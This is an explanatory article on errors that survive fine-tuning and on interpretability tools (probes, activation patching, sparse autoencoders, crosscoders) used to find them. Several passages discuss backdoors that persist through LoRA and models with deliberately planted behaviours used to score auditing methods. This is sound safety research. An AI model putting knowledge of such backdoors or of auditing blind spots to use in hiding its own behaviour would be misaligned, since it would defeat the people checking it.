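# Errors left in fine-tuned models, and whether searching by internal features can find them

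## Fine-tuning, internal features and the errors that remain

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller or more specific set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a network trained on general photographs to read chest X-rays, and a company might fine-tune a language model trained on web text to answer customers. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model. Developers fine-tune because it takes much less computation than the original training. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives figures for GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, of 3,640 units of computation for the original training and about 65 for fine-tuning, which is under 2% as much.

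Fine-tuning usually raises test scores, but it also leaves some old errors in place and creates new ones, and the test set may contain no input that triggers them. A residual failure is any error that a fine-tuned model still makes after passing its usual tests. Behavioural testing looks for such errors by giving the model inputs and reading its outputs. Feature-directed search also examines the model's internals and uses them to choose which inputs to try. People disagree about whether examining the internals is worth the extra effort, and understanding the dispute requires knowing what fine-tuning does, what "internals" means, and how rare the errors can be.

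### The main forms of fine-tuning

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step to reduce the model's prediction error. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the base model's weights, from which training starts, and ΔΦ is the change that makes the right answers in the new data more probable. ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights, 175 billion for GPT-3, so each new task requires storing another full-sized model.

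Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is their way around this. It freezes the base weights and trains a small correction beside them. Where a layer used to multiply its input x by a weight matrix W₀, it now computes

W₀x + BAx

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. The number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, is the rank r. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size that occurs in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million free numbers and a rank-4 update about 98,000. B starts at zero, so at the first step of training the adapted model computes exactly what the base model did. With rank 4, and with adapters on only two of the matrices in each attention layer, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

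LoRA tends to preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning does, according to the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting, on average, in 9 of 12 settings. But less forgetting can also mean that old faults remain. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model and that a trigger in the input sets off. Full fine-tuning on a new task may overwrite them, while LoRA often leaves them working.

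Retraining only the last layer takes even less computation. In an image classifier, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs for each class. If the earlier layers stay fixed, retraining it amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that takes minutes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used it on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows birds against artificial backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the waterbirds are over water and the landbirds over land. The background is therefore a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. A classifier fine-tuned on these images scored 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with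 plain grey, the same classifier scored 93.7%. It had learned the features of the birds nearly as well as a classifier trained without backgrounds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Retraining that layer on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicts the bird shifts weight back to the bird's features.

Language models that talk to the public also go through preference training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give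 answers that the reward model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. According to *WildTrace* (2026), modern recipes typically use imitation, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning together. The "base model" for one round of fine-tuning is therefore often the product of an earlier round.

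### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input (a word or part of a word in a text, or a patch of an image). Later layers work from the activations of earlier ones, so any information the model extracts from an input must be present in its activations in some form.

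Most work on the inside of models assumes that the form is fairly simple. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) puts the assumption this way: a layer represents a large stock of features, each with its own direction f in the space of activations, and a typical activation x is roughly a sum of a few of them,

x ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₖfₖ

with k much smaller than the number of dimensions. A feature in this sense is a direction, or sometimes a single unit, that responds to a recognisable property such as water in the background or text in French. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, warn that the picture may break down for inputs far from those on which researchers identified the direction. A direction that tracks gender in one kind of sentence might stop tracking it when the sentence is about somebody's profession. This is awkward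 for anyone hunting failures, because unusual inputs are where the hunt leads.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small and usually linear predictor trained to read a property off activations. Kirichenko and colleagues used one on two-part images, with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. In one version the digit predicted the right answer perfectly throughout training, and the classifier scored 0% on the worst group of test images in which the two halves disagreed. Yet in two of the three datasets they built this way, logistic regression on the network's last convolutional layer could still identify the lower picture with high accuracy, even though the model made no use of that information. Probes can therefore show that information is present, but not that the model relies on it, a standard caution that *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in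 Bio-statistics* (2025) spells out.

Researchers find out what the model relies on by changing an activation and watching the output. Ablation removes or neutralises a component or feature. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the usual substitutes for the original value: zeros, an average over many inputs, random noise, or the value from a run on a different input. The last is the core of activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from another.

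*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three passes. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. It then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". On the third pass, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the difference is carried elsewhere. Repeating this over many layers, positions and prompt pairs gives a map of where the information travels, though Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the map can change considerably with the measure used and the method for corrupting the input.

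All of this requires the researcher to have a property in mind beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation x into a longer list c, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up dictionary directions in the amounts that c specifies. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trains it to minimise

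L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, equal to the sum of the absolute values in c multiplied by a constant α that the researcher sets. A larger α makes fewer features fire but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. After training, researchers work out what each dictionary entry stands for by looking at the inputs on which it fires.

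Because the penalty adds to the loss for any nonzero value in c, the SAE learns to output values that are too low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this bias shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They separate the choice of which features fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire, and penalise only the choice. *Position* (2025) sets out another design, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values. Both designs still have a more basic limit, because an SAE's dictionary depends on the data it is trained on. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

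Probes, ablation, patching and SAEs are internal, or white-box, tools, meaning that they read or alter activations or weights. Researchers also have tools for comparing a model with its own base, such as the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once.

### Three kinds of residual failure

InstructGPT is a useful example because Ouyang and colleagues measured it in many ways. On their main test, the contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The other measurements showed that many kinds of failure remained.

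Fine-tuned models inherit some failures unchanged from the base model. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social bias. Fine-tuning only partly removes other failures. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source text, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Fine-tuning can also create failures. After preference training, the model did worse than GPT-3 on tasks including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original training text back in reduced these losses considerably, but as Türkoğlu notes, some remained.

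Sorting a given error into one of these kinds is harder than the examples suggest. Although the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%, some of the remaining errors may be new, because the fine-tuned model may invent facts on a few prompts that GPT-3 handled well. Identifying these requires comparing both models on the same inputs. InstructGPT's failures were also easy to find because public benchmarks for them already existed and the rates were high. Failures are harder to find when no benchmark contains them and random testing rarely triggers them.

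### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

If a model fails on 1 input in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of seeing no failures.

Clean test results only put an upper limit on a model's failure rate. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes their rule of thumb, called the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This limit is the rate p at which n clean results in a row would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 1,000, thirty times the true rate in this example. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes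 30,000 clean tests.

Few test sets are that large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for models in use. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the failure, the chance of at least one failure among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which creeps towards certainty as n grows, however small the individual probabilities, so long as they do not shrink towards zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume a one-in-a-million behaviour turns up about 2,500 times a day. Sampling cannot even tell degrees of rarity apart at this end of the scale. When the true rate is far below 1/n, the observed rate is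 almost always zero, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a zero is equally consistent with one in ten billion and with something ten billion times rarer.

Failures are easier to find if some feature of the model picks out inputs on which they are more common. If the failure rate among those inputs is 1 in 100, a test of 300 of them will find at least one failure about 95% of the time.

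| Failure rate among the inputs tested | Number of tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |

The hundredfold saving in the table doesn't include the work of finding inputs on which the feature fires. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the rate where the feature fires is 1 in 100, the feature can fire on at most 1% of inputs, because otherwise the overall failure rate would be higher. Collecting 300 such inputs from ordinary traffic therefore means screening 30,000 or more. For a language model this can still save a lot of work, because reading an activation takes a fraction of the work of generating a full answer and judging it. For an image classifier, screening an input takes nearly as much computation as testing it, so the saving is mainly that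 people have fewer outputs to check. Constructing inputs that make the feature fire avoids the screening, but those inputs may not resemble anything a user would send.

Searching by a feature doesn't help if inputs with that feature fail no more often than the rest. In that case, 300 tests have a 3% chance of finding the failure, as the top row of the table shows. Even with a well-chosen feature, 300 tests without a failure put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate only for inputs with that feature.

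### Feature-directed search in three steps

Feature-directed search consists of choosing a feature, using it to select or build inputs, and running the model on those inputs to confirm that it fails.

Internal tools can help the tester choose which feature to test. The candidate might be a property that a probe can detect but that should not affect the answer, or an SAE feature that activates on the few known errors. In the Waterbirds case, it would be the background. The tester can then search a set of images for waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, where the background points to the wrong class. These make up only 240 of the 4,795 training images. The tester can also build such images, for example by pasting a waterbird onto a forest.

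A careful tester cannot skip the confirming run. Lee and colleagues list problems with using features as explanations. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours at once, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features may explain the same behaviour equally well. They also rate four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three standards. So a suspicious feature is only a lead until the model gives a wrong output on a real input. Ideally, inputs chosen using the feature should also produce a higher rate of wrong outputs than the same number of inputs chosen without it.

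Liu and colleagues apply much the same idea to a language model's partly written answers. Their method fixes the prompt and extends a set number of partial answers, each with a probability weight. At intervals it sorts them into groups, for instance by the model's internal representations, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers, with a combined weight of 0.02, form their own group. The method might continue that group with ten copies of weight 0.002 each, and keep fewer answers from the crowded groups to make room. The total weight of the finished answers that contain the failure is an estimate of its probability. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average whatever the grouping, so grouping by a useless internal signal wastes effort but doesn't bias the result. The method needs a scoring rule that recognises the failure,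 so it does little for a tester who doesn't know what to look for.

Researchers disagree about how much examining a model's internal features helps to find these errors. Some think that searching by features finds failures that ordinary testing misses, while others think that searching by behaviour alone does as well or better. A third view is that results from today's test models cannot show which is right, because many of those models have planted behaviours, which researchers trained in deliberately to score the search methods.

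## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Where a tester should look for errors depends on what fine-tuning does to a model's features. If it builds new ones, the tester can compare the model with its base and examine whatever is new, but that comparison may miss a lot if fine-tuning mostly puts old features to new uses. Researchers have studied the question by examining models' internals before and after fine-tuning, usually on tasks simple enough that they can work out how the model does them.

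### A wrapper over old capabilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they had chosen. In their main experiment, a language model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. A marker at the start of each string indicated which letter to count. In one version, that letter was "a" in 99.9% of the original training examples and "b" in the other 0.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count only "b", on data they had constructed so that "b" often occurred exactly once more than "a".

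The model can get these examples right in two ways. It can learn to count "b", or it can go on counting "a" and add one. Jain and colleagues write the second solution as g(f(x)), where f is the old capability (counting "a") and g is a small change on top of it (adding one), which they call a wrapper. This second solution gives the right answer exactly when the string fits the pattern.

When "b" had been rare in the original training, the fine-tuned model did well only on test strings that fitted the pattern. When "b" had been common (30% of examples), the model learned to count it properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. So the same fine-tuning data can leave an error in one model but not in another, depending on what the base model could already do.

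To check that the old ability was still there, the researchers looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve performance on the old task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each training step), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and reduced performance on the new task. Linear probes could also still recover the count of "a" from the model's intermediate layers. Removing the neurons showed something the probes could not, that the rest of the network could still turn this count into an answer.

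They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. Models whose original training included plenty of "b" recovered the old task within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models trained on little of it took about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting "b" needed 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and succeeded only with the larger learning rate. The wrapped ability came back faster than a new one could form, but the gap was modest for the models trained on little "b", which matter most because the evidence for a wrapper is clearest in them.

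A test on more natural text gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, a classifier found twists in 12% of stories. That is probably close to the classifier's error rate, since it gave the same figure for a control model that had never seen twists in training. After 30 steps of training both models to write twists, the classifier found them in 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories and 31% of the control's. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with 81% to the fine-tuned model's 75%.

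Fine-tuning doesn't always preserve the old computation. The researchers also used Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), to build a model that could count only "a". After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the model still attended to "a". Its attention shifted only when they used a larger learning rate and data in which counting "a" didn't help.

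### The same circuit with better results

The letter-counting models are tiny. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the same thing in Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and three fine-tuned versions of it. In their entity-tracking task, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

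The researchers searched for a circuit, a subset of a model's components that is enough to do the task. The components were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers patched in activations from a scrambled version of the prompt, one path between heads at a time, and kept the paths where patching most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained. The researchers then replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured how well the 72 heads did the task alone.

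| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (full fine-tuning) | 82% | 72% | 88% |

The base model's 72-head circuit also works in all three fine-tuned models, while random sets of 72 heads score about zero. But in the two arithmetic models, it accounts for less than half of the 16-point improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original one, so fine-tuning had added many heads to the circuit.

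The extra heads do the same jobs as the old ones. Some heads collect information about the sentence's structure, others work out and pass along the position of the right object, and a last group, the "value fetchers", uses the position to look up the object itself. To find out which step had improved, the researchers developed cross-model activation patching. It moves activations between two models on the same input, rather than between two runs of one model:

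1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt about boxes and save the output of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, and replace the output of the same heads with the saved values.
3. Let Llama-7B finish its computation and record whether it names the right object.
4. Repeat over many prompts and for each group of heads, and compare the accuracy with that of the unpatched Llama-7B.

Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Patching the heads that pass the position along also helped considerably. Patching worked because the base model's later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations, which might not have been true if fine-tuning had changed how the heads encode information.

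Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms, and caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models.

### New connections on harder tasks

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that such studies chose tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic that the base models did badly, including sums, number sequences and least common multiples. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, their main model, Pythia-1.4B, was right 18% of the time before fine-tuning and about 80% of the time after.

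Their circuits consist of nodes, which are components such as attention heads, and edges, which are the connections that carry one component's output to another. They score each edge by estimating how much the answer would change if it carried the activation from a corrupted input, for example one with a minus in place of a plus:

score = |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ḡ|

Here e is the activation on the edge, and ḡ is the gradient of the loss averaged over five points between the clean and corrupted activations. At several checkpoints during fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores. From one checkpoint to the next, the share of edges that changed was two to three times the share of nodes that changed. Most changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers stayed much the same. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by rewiring existing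 components. They found the same pattern with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and in two larger models.

They then used the changes to improve training by giving a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the extra rank. The method needs a completed round of fine-tuning to find the layers, but the result suggests that the edge changes help identify where the learning happens.

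The choice of task probably explains part of the conflict with Prakash and colleagues. A model that is right 66% of the time has a working mechanism to improve, while one that is right 18% of the time may not. The letter-counting experiments support this explanation, since fine-tuning redirected the model's attention only when the old ability was no use. The two studies also differ in what they measured. Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic, but Prakash and colleagues studied its circuit for tracking boxes, so they measured a side effect of fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the skill they had trained. Neither group examined Goat-7B's circuit for arithmetic, which would have been a more direct comparison.

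The two studies also measured change differently. Prakash and colleagues counted heads, and an increase from 72 to 175 would look large by most standards. Wang and colleagues counted edges with scores above a cut-off. Small changes can move edges with scores near the cut-off into or out of the circuit, while a node may stay in as long as any of its edges does. Some of the difference in how much edges and nodes changed could therefore come from the method. Still, both studies found that most of the old components remained in use.

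### Distorted features in image classifiers

In image classifiers, fine-tuning can damage old features that the model still needs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. They tested the classifiers on images like the training data and on shifted data, such as images from a different source or in a different style.

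On the ten shifted datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probing 66.2%. Linear probing did better on all but CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose images closely resemble the original test images.

At the start of fine-tuning, the new last layer has random weights, so its errors are large. Training reduces them by changing both the last layer and the features in earlier layers to suit the fine-tuning images. Directions in feature space that these images hardly use change little or not at all. The last layer ends up matched to the altered features, so it is poorly matched to shifted images, which rely more on the unaltered directions. This mismatch won't show up on a test set from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

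The proposed remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. Because the last layer starts out nearly right, the early errors are small and the features change less. This method averaged 68.9% accuracy on the shifted datasets and 85.7% on data like the training set, where it was the best of the three methods on five of six datasets. This reasoning depends on the pretrained features being good, and when they aren't, fine-tuning is meant to change them.

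These results fit the Waterbirds experiments, in which only the last layer of a fully fine-tuned classifier needed retraining. The Waterbirds test images recombine birds and backgrounds that the classifier had seen in training, so they use features that fine-tuning had kept consistent with one another, which may not be true of shifted images.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Circuit studies need a task chosen in advance, which someone looking for unknown errors doesn't have. Model diffing looks for differences between two models, typically the same model before and after fine-tuning. Its best-known tool is the crosscoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they describe as a preliminary research note.

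Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes the activation from each, h_base and h_ft. Like other sparse autoencoders it has an encoder, which here turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, and so on. This joint code is the same for both models. Each model has its own decoder, with its own direction dⱼ for every feature j:

ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base

ĥ_ft = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,ft + b_ft

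where b_base and b_ft are constant offsets. A feature is therefore the "same" in both models if it fires on the same text, even when it points in different directions. Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + α Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,ft‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Lindsey and colleagues could instead have joined the two directions into one long vector and used its length. For a feature whose directions both have length 1, the joined vector would have length √2, and removing one direction would reduce the penalty by 29%. With the sum, the total length is 2, and removing one direction halves the penalty. The sum therefore more strongly encourages features that belong to only one model, which is useful for finding differences.

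After training, the lengths show which model uses a feature. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, which in one version is

½ (1 + (‖dⱼ,ft‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,ft‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖))

The score is 0 for a feature that exists only in the base model, 1 for one that exists only in the fine-tuned model, and 0.5 when the feature's direction is equally long in both. Researchers have to choose cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.9, a feature can count as new even when its direction in the base model is up to a fifth as long as in the fine-tuned model.

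### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were at least partly present in the base model. The sparsity penalty can cause this error in two ways.

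The researchers call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature always fires with strength f, and its true direction in one of the models has length c. If the crosscoder gives the direction length b, the squared error is f²(c − b)² and the penalty is αfb. The total is smallest at

b = c − α/(2f)

or at zero if that number is negative. Every direction comes out too short by α/(2f), and any direction shorter than that disappears. Say α/(2f) is 0.3, and the true lengths are 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The crosscoder learns 0.7 and 0. The relative decoder norm should be 0.85, but it comes out as 1, and the feature looks entirely new.

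The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features for each model. A shared feature with length 1 in both models adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Two separate features, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, add f + f = 2f, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with one feature marked as base-only and the other as chat-only, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

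To detect both problems, they take a supposedly new feature and calculate what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They do this separately for the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. If the feature shows up in the missed part, the cause is shrinkage. If it shows up in the reconstruction, the cause is decoupling, because other features represent the same information.

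Their repair, the BatchTopK crosscoder, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, on average 100 at a time in their experiments, and sets the rest to zero. Nothing now pushes the length of a direction towards zero, so shrinkage largely goes away. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept, because that uses two of the available places when one would do. The repaired crosscoder marked fewer features as exclusive to the chat model, but more of them really were. They included features for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not the standard one, features with a high relative decoder norm did more than those with a low one to close the gap between the two models' predictions.

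### Narrow fine-tuning

Chat training changes a model broadly, but fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset may add only one odd behaviour. A fixed feature budget works poorly in that case. A feature that fires rarely and weakly does little to reduce the total reconstruction error, so common shared features take its place.

One response is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) do in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, so that the other model's decoder cannot use those features. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their design found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder, but it usually raised more false alarms too, including shared concepts marked as exclusive. They argue that a safety audit should accept the extra false alarms because missing a feature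 does more harm. That seems right when checking a feature takes little work. If each one requires hundreds of test inputs, checking a long list of false alarms uses up much of the effort the search was supposed to save. Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that they tend to fire often and on several unrelated things.

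Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine a reserved set with a loss aimed directly at the difference between the models. They keep 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave the rest for differences. If a is the base model's activation and b the fine-tuned model's, they add the term

‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

where W_ft and W_base are the two decoders and z contains only the features from the non-shared part. This forces those features to account for what changed, even when the change is too small to matter for the overall reconstruction. To make the changes easier to see, the researchers also have the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. Both models then read all of these answers. The prompts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning topic.

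Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted behaviours. Some had been trained to treat a false statement as fact, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake. Others behaved badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad advice, or expressed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norm and steered with them, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generated text. They counted a success if steering changed the planted behaviour and the texts that most activated the feature also matched that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and two plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or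 five (the paper gives both counts for one of them). Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as a simpler method based on averaged activation differences, except on the cat model, where the simpler method did better.

The researchers knew what they were looking for in each model, which makes a feature easier to recognise. By default they also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, although leaving it out made little difference in the two settings where they tried this. To check for false alarms, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, and every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506. A model fine-tuned on something harmless would have been a harder test, because two identical models have no differences to amplify.

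Steering the base model with these features also often worked. It made the base model endorse the 450°F claim, and it led base models that normally gave no harmful answers to give some. So a feature that the crosscoder ranks as most specific to the fine-tuned model may be a direction that the base model's later layers already respond to. This fits the circuit studies, in which fine-tuning makes new use of existing mechanisms, but it doesn't prove that the base model ever used the direction by itself, because steering pushes activations to values they might not otherwise reach.

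### Errors that run through old features

Even if a crosscoder had no shrinkage, no decoupling and no missed features, its list of new features would still leave out many residual failures.

The clearest case is an error that the fine-tuned model inherits unchanged from the base model, which leaves no difference to find. InstructGPT's unchanged results on tests of social bias may be an example. An error that fine-tuning has only partly removed should appear as a shared feature with less influence on the output. The relative decoder norm is a poor guide to that influence because it compares the lengths of a feature's directions, while the later layers determine how much the feature affects the answer. In the Waterbirds classifier, retraining the last layer changed the influence of the background without changing the features.

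Even a new error can depend on an old feature. The model that counts "a" and adds one has a new part, the wrapper, which a good comparison might find. But finding the wrapper doesn't show which strings the model will get wrong. It fails on strings in which the count of "a" doesn't predict the count of "b", and a tester has to know that the model is still counting "a" to select them. Researchers studying a fine-tuned classifier of PowerShell scripts similarly traced a weakness to a circuit inherited from its base model.

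Some tools follow existing features through fine-tuning. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and fine-tunes its dictionary along with the model to see how each feature changes. Cross-model patching can show whether a shared component has gained or lost influence, but it requires a task on which to measure the effect. A tester can also ablate features that should not affect the answer, whether or not fine-tuning changed them, to see which ones the fine-tuned model relies on.

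## Which errors survive fine-tuning and which it creates

A fine-tuned classifier can make the base model's mistakes even if the developer removes every misleading pattern from the fine-tuning dataset. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) call this bias transfer.

### Biases carried over from the base model

In their main experiment, the researchers planted the bias themselves by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and training a network on the result. They then adapted the network to other datasets in which the square never appeared. When they pasted the square onto test images, the adapted networks misclassified images they otherwise got right, and did so more often than networks whose base model was trained without the square. The bias transferred most when the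 researchers retrained only the last layer, but it also transferred when they retrained every layer. Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the base model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted networks.

A linear classifier helps explain why clean data doesn't remove the bias. For weights w, an input x and a label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the usual loss is

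(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ turns the score w·x into a probability. Each training step therefore changes w by some multiple of x. If none of the new inputs has any component in a direction v, no step changes w along v, and the classifier stays exactly as sensitive to v as before. A yellow square that never appears in the new data is roughly such a direction. In a deep network, an update to an early layer can also change how the network responds to things missing from the new data, which is probably why the bias was weaker when every layer could change.

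Biases that nobody planted also transfer to fine-tuned models. Yellow circles push an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards "tennis ball", and chain-like patterns push it towards "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of animals and vehicles, has neither class. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and overlaid these patterns on the test images. The patterns shifted these classifiers' answers, but not those of classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10. The standard CIFAR-10 test would not have revealed this, because its images don't contain the patterns.

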